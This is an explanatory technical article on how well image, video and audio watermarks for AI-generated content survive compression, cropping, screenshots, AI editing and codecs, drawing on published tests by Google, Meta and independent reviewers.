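Changing the settings between compressions makes the outcome harder to predict. *Evaluating Strong Idempotence of Image Codec* (Zhang and Xu, 2023) defines an ideal compression method as one where compressing a picture several times at varying quality gives the same result as compressing it once at the lowest of those qualities. Plain rounding doesn't have this property. A pattern strength of 16 rounded to the nearest multiple of 13 becomes 13, an error of 3. If a milder compression first rounds it to the nearest multiple of 10,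 it becomes 20, which the second compression rounds to 26, an error of 10.

Some pictures are also harder to mark than others, and they tend to fail every time. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that altered copies of one source succeed or fail together far more often than independent items would. If compression and resizing, applied separately, each defeat the detector on 10% of pictures, then 90% of pictures pass both tests when the same ones fail each time, and 80% do when the failures don't overlap. Testing the operations separately doesn't show which is true, and neither figure includes the extra damage from applying both operations to the same picture. Reliably measuring how well a watermark survives a chain of apps requires testing the whole chain.

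### How tests can flatter a watermark

Gowal and colleagues argue that many published tests make watermarks look more robust than they would be in use, partly because researchers set a new threshold for each distortion. Compression or blurring can change the scores of unmarked pictures as well as marked ones, so a threshold chosen for blurred pictures may work very well on them. In practice, someone checking a file doesn't know what has happened to it and has to use one threshold for everything. Gowal and colleagues use a single threshold in their own tests, but they set it so that false positives average 0.1% across the harshest versions of all the distortions, so the rate for a particular distortion can be higher.

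They also object to calculating false positive rates as if each bit were a fair, independent coin toss, as in the 48-bit example. Real decoders can favour certain bits or produce bits that tend to agree with each other. In an extreme case, the 48 bits would form 24 pairs in which both bits always match or both fail. About one in 7,200 unmarked pictures would then reach 41 matches, over 400 times as many as the coin-toss calculation predicts.

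Fernandez and colleagues had found this problem in their own decoder, where one bit came out as 1 for 95% of unmarked pictures. They added a correction step that made the bits less biased and less dependent on each other, though one bit still came out the same way 68% of the time. They then compared 1.4 million unmarked photos with ten random messages. The false positive rate closely matched the coin-toss calculation, though it was slightly lower than calculated for rates below one in a million. So the assumption can work well enough, but it needs to be checked for each decoder.

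Such checks require many pictures, which explains the appeal of the formula. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that showing a false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, with 95% confidence, would take 3,688 independent unmarked items with no false alarms. By the same calculation, showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3.7 million items.

Another criticism concerns tests at one fixed strength, such as a single JPEG quality or a 90-degree rotation. Researchers usually pick a strong setting and assume that milder ones are easier, but a neural network can handle a 90-degree rotation and fail on one of a few degrees. Gowal and colleagues also note that some well-known studies leave out flips, small rotations or common kinds of noise. Their own benchmark applies 30 transformations, first at random strengths and then at the most severe setting. This design is better, but Google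 DeepMind chose the transformations while developing the watermark, so a test by outsiders on different ones would be stronger evidence.

### Detectors that can abstain

Instead of the coin-toss formula, Gowal and colleagues recommend conformal p-values, which rank a new picture's score among real examples. The operator sets aside two calibration sets that played no part in training, one of unmarked pictures and one of marked pictures, and records their scores. The detector then computes two numbers for each new picture:

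- p₀ = (1 + the number of unmarked examples that score at least as high) / (number of unmarked examples + 1)
- p₁ = (1 + the number of marked examples that score at least as low) / (number of marked examples + 1)

A small p₀ means the score would be unusually high for an unmarked picture, and a small p₁ means it would be unusually low for a marked one. Suppose there are 9,999 examples of each kind, and the operator accepts a false positive rate of 0.1% and is willing to call 1% of marked pictures unmarked. If only four unmarked examples score at least as high as the new picture, p₀ is 5/10,000, or 0.05%, and the detector can rule out "unmarked". If p₀ is 40% and p₁ is 0.2%, it can rule out "marked". A badly compressed picture might have a p₀ of 2% and a p₁ of 3%. The detector then can't rule out either and abstains, whereas an ordinary detector would report that it found no watermark.

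The method can also test which known payloads fit the bits in a picture. If several fit, the detector can abstain from choosing one. Gowal and colleagues say the number that fit often indicates whether somebody has tampered with the picture.

Conformal p-values need no assumption about how individual bits behave, but they require calibration pictures that resemble the ones the detector will check. They also require many unmarked examples, because with n of them p₀ can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). A false positive rate of one in a million would take about a million examples. Small sets are risky even for modest targets. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate using 100 unmarked pictures, then tested them on 500 others and found that the actual rates departed from 1%.

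How often a detector abstains depends largely on the marked examples. If they are all unaltered generator outputs, almost any damaged picture will score unusually low by comparison, and the detector will classify it as unmarked. If they include heavily compressed copies, a low score no longer rules out a watermark, so the detector abstains more often, including on ordinary photos. When handling has completely destroyed a mark, the picture scores like any unmarked one, and the detector can't distinguish the two whatever examples it uses.

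## Image watermarks after compression, resizing, cropping and screenshots

Compression lowers an image watermark's detection score because it erases part of the hidden pattern. Cropping also lowers the score, because the pattern in the remaining pixels is no longer where the detector expects it. The better watermarks now survive almost any single compression, but several of them still fail after a crop.

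### What JPEG discards

JPEG first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. At common settings it then halves the width and height of the two colour layers, because people see fine colour detail poorly. Four neighbouring pixels keep their own brightness values but share one average value in each colour layer, so 12 numbers become 6. If a watermark makes one pixel slightly redder and its neighbour slightly less red, the two colour changes cancel out. This step doesn't affect a watermark in the brightness layer.

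JPEG next rounds the strengths of the 64 patterns that make up each block of 8 by 8 pixels. How much of a watermark is lost in this step depends largely on how coarse the watermark is. Suppose two watermarks each change every pixel of a plain grey block by 2 brightness levels, on a scale from 0 to 255. One is a checkerboard that alternates from pixel to pixel. The other brightens the left half and darkens the right half. The table shows what happens to each with JPEG's standard brightness steps at quality 50.

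| Watermark in the block | Strength in its main pattern | Rounding step | Strength after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 13 | 99 | 0 |
| Light half and dark half | 14.5 | 11 | 11 |

The checkerboard disappears, while the coarser watermark keeps about three-quarters of its strength. At quality 80, the quantization steps shrink to 40 for the checkerboard and 4 for the coarser watermark, but the checkerboard still rounds to zero.

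A watermark that has to survive JPEG therefore needs fairly coarse changes in brightness, which are also easier to see. Many systems get this coarseness from how they handle large pictures. For example, in their tests, Gowal and colleagues calculated TrustMark's pattern on a 256 by 256 pixel version of the picture, then stretched the pattern to full size. On a picture 1,536 pixels wide, each point of the pattern would be six pixels wide, so the pattern would contain little of the fine detail that JPEG removes first.

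### Why cropping does a different kind of harm

A watermark might lighten or darken each of 64 spots in a row in a random pattern, with a detector that counts how many spots match that pattern. In the intact picture, all 64 match. If someone crops the picture so that every spot moves one place along, about 32 match, the same as in an unmarked picture. The watermark is still there, and a detector that corrected for the shift could recover nearly all the matches, whereas the effects of compression can't be reversed in this way.

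Resizing a whole picture usually causes little misalignment, because many detectors first scale every picture to a fixed grid. TrustMark uses a grid of 256 by 256 pixels, and SynthID-O, the version of Google's watermark available to partners, uses 512 by 512. If a platform shrinks a picture from 1,536 to 1,080 pixels across, the detector's scaling realigns the watermark pattern, and the picture has lost only some fine detail. However, Google DeepMind (2023) wrote when introducing SynthID that simple edits such as resizing could destroy some earlier invisible watermarks.

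Cropping makes this scaling step misalign the watermark. If someone cuts the right-hand quarter off a picture 1,000 pixels wide, TrustMark's detector stretches the remaining 750 pixels across its 256 columns. The part of the watermark at pixel 600 then lands in column 205 instead of column 154, while points near the left edge hardly move. Sliding the picture sideways can't correct this uneven shift. The detector would have to work out both the scale and the position of the crop.

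Designers can train the detector on cropped pictures until it recognises the pattern in many positions, or repeat the pattern across the picture. They can also have the detector try many alignments, though this requires a stricter threshold. None of these methods recovers the evidence in the part that was cut off, so a crop that keeps a third of the picture keeps about a third of the evidence.

Cropping also makes the next JPEG compression more harmful, unless it removes a multiple of 8 pixels from both the top and the left. JPEG divides an image into 8×8-pixel blocks starting at the top left corner, so any other crop shifts the block boundaries. The next compression then rounds the image again, even at the same quality setting, because the values from the last compression no longer fit the rounding steps.

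### Marks added after generation and marks made during it

SynthID-Image, TrustMark and Meta's Content Seal are patterns that software adds to a finished picture. The distortions they survive depend mainly on how that software was trained. Gowal and colleagues explain that Google chose this type because it works with any generator and needs only one detector, whereas a mark built into a generator is tied to that model, so a company with many models and versions would need many detectors.

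Other watermarks are added while the generator makes the picture. Stable Signature, the 48-bit watermark described earlier, is a borderline case. The generator adds it in its last stage, which turns a compressed internal version of the picture into pixels. The watermark is still a faint pattern in those pixels, so it should behave much like one added afterwards. Fernandez and colleagues report detecting the watermark in more than 90% of pictures cropped to a tenth of their content, at a false positive rate below one in a million.

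Tree-Ring puts its watermark in the random noise from which a diffusion model, the most common kind of image generator, starts. The model removes this noise step by step until a picture appears. Tree-Ring sets certain frequencies in the starting noise so that they form concentric rings when plotted. To check a picture, the detector runs the model backwards, estimates the starting noise and looks for the rings. The starting noise shapes the layout of the whole picture, so compression and blurring, which mostly remove fine detail, should do the mark little harm. Rotation is also less of a problem than usual, because it doesn't change the shape of the rings. But enlarging a crop to full size changes their radii. In its review of earlier work, *Editing Away the Evidence* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) says that Tree-Ring survives common processing but only some geometric changes.

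Gaussian Shading also hides its mark in the starting noise. In its simplest form, each payload bit sets the sign of certain noise values, and the system repeats every bit many times across the image. The detector estimates the noise and takes a majority vote for each bit. This should work well against compression, because scattered errors rarely change a majority, but poorly against rotations and flips, which move the values so that the detector counts them toward the wrong bits. Gowal and colleagues point out that the tests published with Gaussian Shading left out rotations and flips.

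Detecting a watermark in a diffusion model's starting noise requires running the model backwards. This takes far more computing than reading a pattern from pixels, and Google expects to check pictures orders of magnitude more often than it marks them. Ding, Yan and colleagues (2026) report in *ONRW* that Tree-Ring, which marks the starting noise, can also change what the picture shows.

Ding and colleagues' own method combines the two types. It converts a finished picture into noise, adjusts the noise until a detector can read the payload, and regenerates the picture. It marks only objects in the foreground, on the theory that people who crop a picture usually keep its subject. Ding and colleagues report that the method beats Stable Signature by an average of 10% across 12 transformations. The comparison isn't independent, and because both methods involve a generator, it doesn't show whether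 marks made during generation last longer than marks added afterwards.

### How SynthID-O did in Google's tests

Gowal and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They watermarked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, and put them through 30 transformations that anyone could apply with a phone or a social media app. The transformations included rotations, flips, brightness changes, photo filters, and added text or logos, as well as changes that software makes automatically, such as compression. Human raters helped choose how strong to make the transformations so that the altered pictures still looked reasonable and showed the same thing.

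The comparison covers SynthID-O, not the watermark that Google puts on its own pictures. The other watermarks are Adobe's TrustMark, Microsoft's InvisMark, the academic system StegaStamp, and Meta's VideoSeal and WAM, some in two versions. All of them add the mark after generation. The table shows true positive rates, rounded to whole percentages, for five of the eight watermarks, with false positives set to average 0.1% across the harshest transformations. The strength of each change is random in the first six rows and at its maximum in the last two.

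| Type of change | SynthID-O | WAM | VideoSeal 1.0 | TrustMark-Q | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 81% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Overlaid text or logos | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quality, such as compression | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spatial, such as rotation | 100% | 84% | 68% | 41% | 25% |
| Several changes combined | 100% | 96% | 85% | 65% | 50% |
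| Spatial, harshest | 100% | 76% | 52% | 26% | 16% |
| Combined, harshest | 98% | 56% | 31% | 21% | 27% |

All five watermarks survive compression, noise and other losses of quality almost perfectly, but only SynthID-O survives spatial changes that reliably. StegaStamp's pattern is visible, and in a separate study with 10,000 ratings per watermark, people noticed more flaws in its pictures than in any other system's. Its detector still misses three-quarters of the marked pictures after spatial changes, which shows that a stronger pattern does not solve misalignment.

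JPEG compression damaged the three watermarks left out of the table more than those in it. At the harshest quality settings, the detectors found InvisMark in about 76% of pictures, and TrustMark-P and the older VideoSeal in 82% to 85%. Whether a watermark survives JPEG compression therefore depends on its design, and a buyer can't assume that it will.

SynthID-O's overall detection rate is 99.98% at random strengths and 99.72% at the harshest, which is 9 and 16 percentage points higher, respectively, than the next best system, WAM. SynthID-O benefits from having a separate output for detection. When the researchers judged it by matching payload bits instead, the rate for the harshest combinations fell from 98% to about 92%. On average, 89% of the 136 payload bits were correct in those pictures.

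Google's researchers chose the transformations themselves. They used only photographs, because realistic pictures are the most likely source of misinformation, so the results are weaker evidence about logos and drawings.

The harshest setting isn't always the hardest for a detector. WAM's detector found the watermark in 84% of pictures after the strongest colour changes, but in only 81% after colour changes of random strength.

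### What outsiders have found

Reuters tested Meta's Content Seal in July 2026, the week Meta released the Muse Image generator and a preview of its detection tool. According to the Reuters story in GDN Online, the tool verified all 40 original pictures the journalists had generated. After they cropped the pictures to about a third to a half of their original size, the tool failed to verify 22 of them (55%).

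With 40 pictures, the true failure rate for crops like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%, and even 40% would be high for such an ordinary edit. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the watermark should survive common edits, but that heavy cropping may remove it. Its launch announcement was less cautious, saying the watermark stays intact "even when cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted", as quoted by AI or Not, a company that sells a competing detector.

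AI or Not ran 205 AI-generated images through Meta's tool, both untouched and cropped, and reported in its headline that the tool catches 35%. AI or Not has a commercial interest in a low figure, so Reuters's test is better evidence.

The 45% for Meta's Content Seal and the near-perfect spatial results for Google's SynthID-O come from different tests and can't be compared directly. Reuters used severe crops, while Google averaged over several kinds of spatial change and set its own limits on their severity. A direct comparison would require cropping Google's and Meta's pictures in the same way and running both detectors.

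Few tests have used real platforms, but the one by Rijsbosch and colleagues favours SynthID, since the signals that Google's and OpenAI's tools detect were among the few left in the downloaded images. Some of those images came from X and TikTok, so the watermark evidently can survive those platforms' resizing and compression. The test included only a handful of watermarked images, too few to establish how often it does. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) also takes a favourable view, as its title indicates, though a watermark that is hard to break may still fail if the image is badly cropped.

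Usage limits partly explain why outside tests are so small. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* gives a quota of about 10 image checks in 24 hours for the Gemini app. At that rate, one account would need 100 days to check 1,000 pictures, and an experiment that compares several kinds of handling must check each picture several times. Google fully released its detector to the public on 7 October 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally, will work on Apple's models*), which may make larger tests easier.

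Anyone who checks for a watermark through Gemini is also testing the chatbot's reliability. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, an article for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, describes how Gemini first reported a SynthID watermark in a video file and later contradicted itself about the same file. Because the file hadn't changed, the contradiction isn't evidence about the watermark's durability. A tester who asked only once could easily have counted Gemini's answer as a lost watermark or a false alarm.

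Some detectors miss pictures from their own company's tools. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors at 13 AI companies after the EU and Californian transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026. Seven companies appeared to have none. Among the rest, only one company's detector identified all the images from its own tool. A useful robustness test therefore has to start with unaltered files, as Reuters's did, or testers may attribute a miss to cropping when the detector would have missed the original picture too.

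Detectors also produce false positives. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector described five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the detector. These five cases don't establish the overall false positive rate. If the update made the threshold stricter, the detector will now miss more images whose watermarks have been damaged.

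### Screenshots, photographs of screens and prints

A screenshot does fairly little damage to the pixels, but the material around the picture is a bigger problem. The detector scales the whole screenshot, including buttons and captions, to fit its grid, so if the picture fills only the middle 60% of the height, the watermark appears too small and in the wrong place. This is probably why Google tells users to crop a screenshot tightly around the picture for the best accuracy, and not to upload a collage of several images. Unlike someone who receives a cropped picture, a person with the full screenshot can correct the framing by cutting away the extra material.

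Photographing a screen is much harsher. The camera is rarely exactly parallel to the display, so the watermark is stretched by different amounts in different places. The display's pixel grid can also interfere with the grid of the camera's sensor and produce wavy bands, known as moiré. The phone then sharpens the photo, reduces noise, adjusts the colours and compresses the file. The detector has to handle misalignment and lost detail at once, and in Google's tests combined changes were the hardest category for SynthID-O. The failure described earlier (EBU Spotlight, 2026) fits this pattern.

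Printing and scanning a picture does similar damage. The printer turns smooth tones into tiny dots of a few inks, which changes the fine detail and shifts the colours. The scanner adds a slight rotation if the paper isn't straight, but a flatbed scanner avoids the perspective distortion of a handheld photo.

Qi and colleagues describe StegaStamp as emphasising robustness to printing and photographing. Its strong, fairly visible pattern helps, as does a second neural network that finds the four corners of the marked picture in a photo and straightens the picture before the decoder reads the payload. Cropping removes those corners, so a watermark that withstands printing can still fail when somebody trims the edges.

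### Editing with AI

Ordinary editing software changes an image's existing pixels, while many AI editing tools generate new ones. When someone asks such an AI tool to brighten a face or remove a passer-by, the rest of the picture may look unchanged even though the tool has redrawn the whole image.

Qi and colleagues argue that this can erase a watermark without anybody intending it. A diffusion-based editor first mixes the picture with random noise:

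*noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise*

The number *a* lies between 0 and 1, and is lower for stronger edits. The editor then removes the noise step by step while following the user's instruction. The model has learned what ordinary pictures look like, and they don't contain the watermark's faint artificial pattern, so it tends to remove the pattern along with the noise.

By a rough calculation, a stronger edit causes many more errors in reading a watermark's payload. Suppose a watermark changes each pixel by 2 of 255 brightness levels, and the editor uses standard noise on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. At *a* = 0.5, the noise at each pixel is about 64 times as strong as the watermark. A detector that combined all 262,144 pixels of a 512 by 512 picture could still detect a known pattern. But a 136-bit payload leaves only about 1,900 pixels for each bit, so about a quarter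 of the bits would be read incorrectly. With a lighter edit, at *a* = 0.9, only about 2% would be.

These figures are optimistic because they exclude interference from the picture itself and the effect of the model's redrawing. Still, they suggest that a watermark may remain readable after a light touch-up, and that after a stronger edit the detector may find the watermark but be unable to read its payload.

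Qi and colleagues describe the numbers in their results tables as "hypothetical but realistic", so the paper offers a theory of the damage but doesn't measure it. The theory is plausible for faint patterns in the pixels. The researchers suggest that marks made during generation may survive better because they are part of the picture's structure, but a large enough edit changes the structure too.

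Learned image compression, including the new JPEG AI standard, may also remove watermarks. One neural network reduces the picture to a compact description and another reconstructs the picture from it, so a watermark survives only if the description includes it. Gowal and colleagues say they made sure SynthID-Image withstands weak versions of a similar network, the variational autoencoder, and Ding and colleagues report strong resistance to compression by neural autoencoders. Both results are encouraging, but JPEG AI uses its own networks and settings, so it needs to be tested separately.

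AI editing can also add a watermark. Google Photos began marking pictures edited with its Reimagine tool in February 2025, though some edits, such as changing the colour of a small flower in the background, may be too small to mark and detect, according to Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025). A picture from another company's generator could therefore lose its first watermark in an edit and gain Google's. A checker could still tell that AI had been involved, but might wrongly attribute the original to Google. If the edit removed the first watermark and the editing tool didn't add one, the checker would find no watermark.

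## Video watermarks after transcoding and clipping

A video is a series of still pictures, usually 24 to 60 per second, so a company can put an image watermark into every frame. Platforms compress video much harder than photos, which damages the watermark more, but a detector can combine the evidence from hundreds of frames.

### What a platform does to an uploaded video

A platform's servers decode an uploaded video and compress it again in several versions, for example 1,080, 720 and 480 pixels high, each with its own bitrate (the amount of data per second). They may also lower the frame rate, say from 60 to 30 frames per second. The viewer's app picks a version to suit the connection, so two people who save the same post can get files whose watermarks are damaged to quite different degrees.

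At 5 million bits per second and 30 frames per second, the average frame gets about 21 kilobytes. A JPEG photo of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels often takes several hundred. Video compression methods, called codecs, achieve this by storing only occasional frames in full. Common codecs include H.264, its successor HEVC (also called H.265) and the newer AV1. They build most frames out of blocks, and for each block the encoder does three things:

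1. It searches nearby frames for a patch that looks like the block.
2. It records where that patch is.
3. It subtracts the patch from the block and compresses the difference, with rounding much like JPEG's.

When a video encoder copies a patch from another frame, it also stores the difference between the copy and the actual patch, but a faint difference rounds to zero and the viewer sees only the copy. If a car moves 40 pixels to the right between two frames while the watermark's pattern stays fixed to the screen, the encoder copies the car together with the piece of pattern over it, which ends up 40 pixels out of place. The correction would be only a few brightness levels, so it rounds to zero. A pattern that changes from frame to frame has the same problem, because each change is also a faint difference.

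*Video Seal* (Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues, 2024), which presents an open video watermark from Meta, tested the same watermarks on photos and videos. After JPEG compression of photos, TrustMark kept practically all its payload bits and Video Seal kept 99%. After H.264 and HEVC compression of videos, TrustMark kept 87% on average and Video Seal kept 85%. Part of this gap between photos and videos arises because some of the video settings were very harsh.

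Changing the frame rate seems to affect video watermarks less than compression does. *VideoMarkBench* (2025), which compared video watermarks, found that they all withstood averaging, swapping and removing frames but were more vulnerable to JPEG and MPEG-4 compression.

### Marking single frames or whole clips

Video Seal works on single frames. Like TrustMark, it computes its pattern on a 256 by 256 pixel version of the frame, then stretches the pattern to full size. To save computing time, it does this only for every fourth frame and copies the pattern to the next three. The detector gives each payload bit a score in every frame, positive for 1 and negative for 0, then averages the scores over all the frames it reads, regardless of their order.

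Other systems spread the payload across frames. *COVER* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which one neural network condenses a clip into a compact description, a second writes the payload into it, and a third turns it back into video. The detector condenses the received clip and reads the payload from the new description. This should help the payload survive compression, because the description mainly holds the coarse structure that codecs preserve.

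VideoShield hides its payload in a generator's starting noise, as Gaussian Shading does for images, so it can mark only newly generated video. Its decoder expects a fixed number of frames. *VideoMark* (2025), which presents a rival method, excluded VideoShield from its tests of inserted and dropped frames because the decoder's output was no longer comparable. Trimming a clip could damage such a watermark more than compressing it.

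### How many weak frames add up

Suppose the score for a payload bit has a true value of 1 in every frame, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 8. A single frame then gives the right bit 55% of the time. Averaging *T* frames leaves the true value at 1 but reduces the noise's standard deviation to 8/√*T* if the errors in different frames are independent. With 64 frames, the standard deviation falls to 1 and the bit is right 84% of the time.

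In practice the errors are correlated, because neighbouring frames show the same scene and the codec copies damaged blocks from one frame to the next. If the errors in any two frames have a correlation of *r*, the noise in the average is:

*8 × √((1 + (T − 1) × r) / T)*

As *T* grows, this approaches 8√*r* instead of zero. With *r* = 0.1, bit accuracy cannot exceed about 65%, however long the video is. The table shows both cases for a 256-bit payload. The detector requires 167 matching bits, the threshold Kazempourradi and colleagues use to keep false positives below one in a million.

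| Frames read | Bit accuracy, independent errors | Detection rate | Bit accuracy, *r* = 0.1 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 5% | 59% | 2% |
| 16 | 69% | 92% | 62% | 19% |
| 64 | 84% | Practically 100% | 64% | 42% |
| 256 | 98% | Practically 100% | 65% | 51% |

Cutting a clip from 64 frames to 16 hardly changes the detection rate if errors in different frames are independent, but more than halves it if they are correlated. A short clip also tends to show only one scene. Errors should be less correlated between frames from different scenes, so a video with several scenes gives the detector more evidence than a static shot of the same length.

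Adding unmarked video can also hide a watermark. If a marked clip of 16 frames is put into a compilation of 256 frames and the detector averages over the whole file, the true value drops to 1/16 and the noise to 1/2, which brings bit accuracy back to 55%. The detector would almost never find the watermark in the compilation, but would find it 92% of the time in the clip alone if errors were independent. It could check short stretches separately, but would then need a stricter threshold.

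Fernandez and colleagues compressed, cropped and dimmed watermarked videos, and found that bit accuracy rose as the detector pooled more frames. Giving more weight to the frames with the clearest scores helped only slightly.

### Codec tests

In these tests, a setting called the constant rate factor (CRF) controls the strength of compression. A higher CRF produces a smaller file and more damage, but the same value has different effects in different codecs. A common default for H.264 is 23.

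The table shows how many of the 96 payload bits survived in Meta's own tests of the first version of Video Seal. The detector read the first three seconds of each video. The crop removed half the picture's area, and the dimming halved its brightness.

| Handling | CRF 30 | CRF 40 | CRF 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.264 | 97% | 89% | 72% |
| HEVC | 96% | 76% | 54% |
| H.264, then crop and dimming | 89% | 72% | 58% |

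A 96-bit payload needs 72 matching bits, or 75%, to keep false positives below one in a million. An average video would pass after H.264 compression at CRF 40, but would narrowly fail if it were also cropped and dimmed, because only 72% of the bits would match. The crop alone left 97% of the bits correct and the dimming alone 99%. If the three steps had caused errors independently, about 86% of the bits would have survived all of them. TrustMark, an image watermark, kept practically every bit after H.264 at CRF 30, but dropped to 52%, close to chance, after the three steps combined.

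Kazempourradi and colleagues tested the current 256-bit version of Video Seal on six 2.5-second clips, using H.264 at CRF 23. On average, 98.6% of the bits were correct, with 92.2% in the worst clip. All six clips passed the matching test, but only four kept the whole payload. Doubling the watermark's strength preserved every bit in all six clips but clearly reduced picture quality. At more than five times the default strength, bit accuracy dropped to 95.4%, and no clip kept its whole payload. The researchers attribute this to the codec damaging such a strong pattern and to the detector not having been trained on it. Six clips are too few for firm conclusions about how often the watermark survives.

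The bits read from a video watermark can depend on the computer. In one test, a server and an Apple laptop read the same 12 marked videos, and their readings differed by one or two bits in two of the videos because the machines converted colours slightly differently. This hardly affects a matching test, but one wrong bit spoils an identifying number that has no error correction.

Cao and colleagues ran a larger comparison, with 500 AI-generated clips and 12 codec settings. The table shows bit accuracy for seven of those settings.

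| Codec and CRF | Video Seal | VideoShield | COVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV1, 45 | 67.5% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| AV1, 63 | 51.3% | 77.8% | 83.2% |
| H.264, 23 | 94.2% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| H.264, 35 | 62.1% | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| H.264, 45 | 50.5% | 75.9% | 85.3% |
| HEVC, 26 | 86.4% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| HEVC, 50 | 50.2% | 68.9% | 73.7% |

Video Seal does far worse here than in Meta's tests, probably in part because these clips had only 16 frames of 256 by 256 pixels, which gave the detector much less data to pool. The strength setting may also have contributed. The marked clips had a PSNR, a measure of closeness to the original, of about 31 decibels, compared with 48 in Meta's tests. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured a similar value, 32, when they set the strength so high that Video Seal became less robust. The comparison may therefore understate Video Seal's robustness.

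COVER has the highest bit accuracy but not the highest detection rate. Averaged over all 12 settings, the detector accepted 71% of COVER's videos and 97% of VideoShield's. COVER's payload is only eight bits long, and a video passes only if all eight are correct. Even then, one unmarked video in 256 would pass by chance, a false positive rate about 4,000 times higher than one in a million. Practical use would require a longer payload, and Cao and colleagues did not test how well one would survive.

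### What Google, OpenAI and Meta disclose

Google marks AI-generated video with SynthID and lets the public check for the watermark, but the detailed test results described earlier are for SynthID-O on photographs. Those tests didn't include a video codec, so they don't show how often a SynthID video watermark survives transcoding. The EBU warns that the detector may work poorly on very compressed files but gives no rate, and the platform test by Rijsbosch and colleagues was too small to estimate one.

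OpenAI's verification tool accepts images and audio but not video. According to the EBU, some journalists and researchers check screenshots from videos instead. A negative result means very little, because a screenshot gives the tool only one frame to check. Older Sora videos may also never have had a SynthID watermark, since OpenAI mentions SynthID only for images and audio.

Meta's Content Seal detector also accepts videos, but Reuters tested it only on images. Meta has published much more about Video Seal, its open model. Its results for Video Seal may not apply to Content Seal, which could use a different model, watermark strength or detection threshold.

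File size limits can make a video harder to check. Meta's detector accepts videos of up to 50 megabytes and Google's up to 100. At 8 million bits per second, these limits allow about 50 and 100 seconds of video, respectively. Someone with a longer video has to trim or compress it first. Trimming is usually better, provided the suspicious part stays in, because compression damages every frame.

### Captions, reframing and new soundtracks

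Reposted videos are often edited as well as re-encoded. Kazempourradi and colleagues embedded Video Seal watermarks in 120 five-second clips and made 24 altered versions of each, with changes such as captions, logos, crops, a lower frame rate and a simulated screen recording. The detector found the expected payload in 92% of the altered copies. It still worked after crops, flips, rotations, added black bars, and the insertion of excerpts into other clips. The test checked for a known payload, so the result doesn't show how often the detector could identify an unknown video.

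The watermark did not survive picture-in-picture, in which the researchers shrank each clip to half size and placed it on top of another video, as people do in reaction videos. This causes the same misalignment as an uncropped screenshot. Cropping to the inset before checking for the watermark should help, because shrinking alone does Video Seal little harm. A caption is less of a problem because it covers only a small part of the frame and leaves the rest of the pattern in place.

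A watermark may be less likely to survive vertical reframing than these tests suggest. Cropping a widescreen video to a vertical one keeps the full height but only 32% of the width. Video Seal's detector then stretches this strip to a square, which makes the pattern about three times too wide. In training, Meta's researchers never cropped a side to less than 70% of its length. Some editing apps also move the crop to follow a speaker, which shifts the pattern by a different amount in each frame, so pooling may not help. None of the tests above measured a crop this narrow or one that moves. Other apps keep the whole picture and fill the space above and below it, which shrinks the picture to about a third of the frame's height.

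A screen recording has the same framing problem as a screenshot, and the phone also compresses the video again, often at a different frame rate. In simulated screen recordings, the watermark failed on at least a few clips. Phones and apps differ, so the simulation can't show how often the watermark would fail in real recordings.

A video file holds its pictures and sound as separate tracks, and each can have its own watermark. Replacing an AI-generated voice with music removes the watermark in the voice but doesn't affect the one in the pictures. If somebody puts an AI-generated voice over genuine footage, only the soundtrack has a watermark, and a detector that reads only the pictures will find nothing. A checker therefore needs to test both tracks and report which one the result applies to.

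## Audio watermarks after codecs, phone calls and re-recording

A synthetic voice can reach people through a video's soundtrack, a voice message or a phone call, and each route changes the sound differently. In tests, the best-known open audio watermarks survive MP3 compression and the loss of high frequencies on telephone lines. They often fail after noise suppression, pitch changes or compression by a neural codec, which replaces the whole waveform.

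### Hiding where codecs save space

A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. This effect, called auditory masking, can hide a watermark from listeners. According to *Deep Audio Watermarks are Shallow* (O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues, 2025), the watermark signal is often 20 to 30 decibels weaker than the speech, or between a hundredth and a thousandth of its power.

MP3 and AAC encoders split sound into narrow frequency bands and round the values in each band, using larger steps where masking will hide the error. *Audio Codec Augmentation for Robust Collaborative Watermarking of Speech Synthesis* (2024) explains that codecs can remove classic watermarks because both often rely on similar models of hearing.

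Suppose the rounding step in a band is 40 and the watermark raises every value by 10. About three-quarters of the values still round to the same number, and the rest go up by 40. The average increase is still 10, so a detector that pools thousands of values can find the pattern. In a quiet band where every value stays below 20 even with the watermark, all the values round to zero and the watermark is lost. At lower bitrates the encoder uses larger steps, so more bands round to zero.

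### AudioSeal and WavMark

Researchers usually compare audio watermarks against AudioSeal, an open watermark from Meta. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues designed it to show which parts of a recording are AI-generated (*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, 2024). Its two neural networks, a generator and a detector, are trained together, much like the encoder and decoder of an image watermark. The generator takes speech sampled 16,000 times per second and a 16-bit message, and uses them to compute a faint waveform that it adds to the speech. The detector scores every sample for the presence of the watermark and reads the message. Training simulates distortions including filters, noise and MP3 compression. It also penalises wrongly labelled samples and uses a model of auditory masking to measure audible changes.

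To judge a whole recording, the software averages the scores of all the samples or counts how many exceed a limit. If somebody inserts two seconds of marked speech into a minute of genuine speech, the average may be only about 3%, but the individual scores would still show a marked stretch of 32,000 samples.

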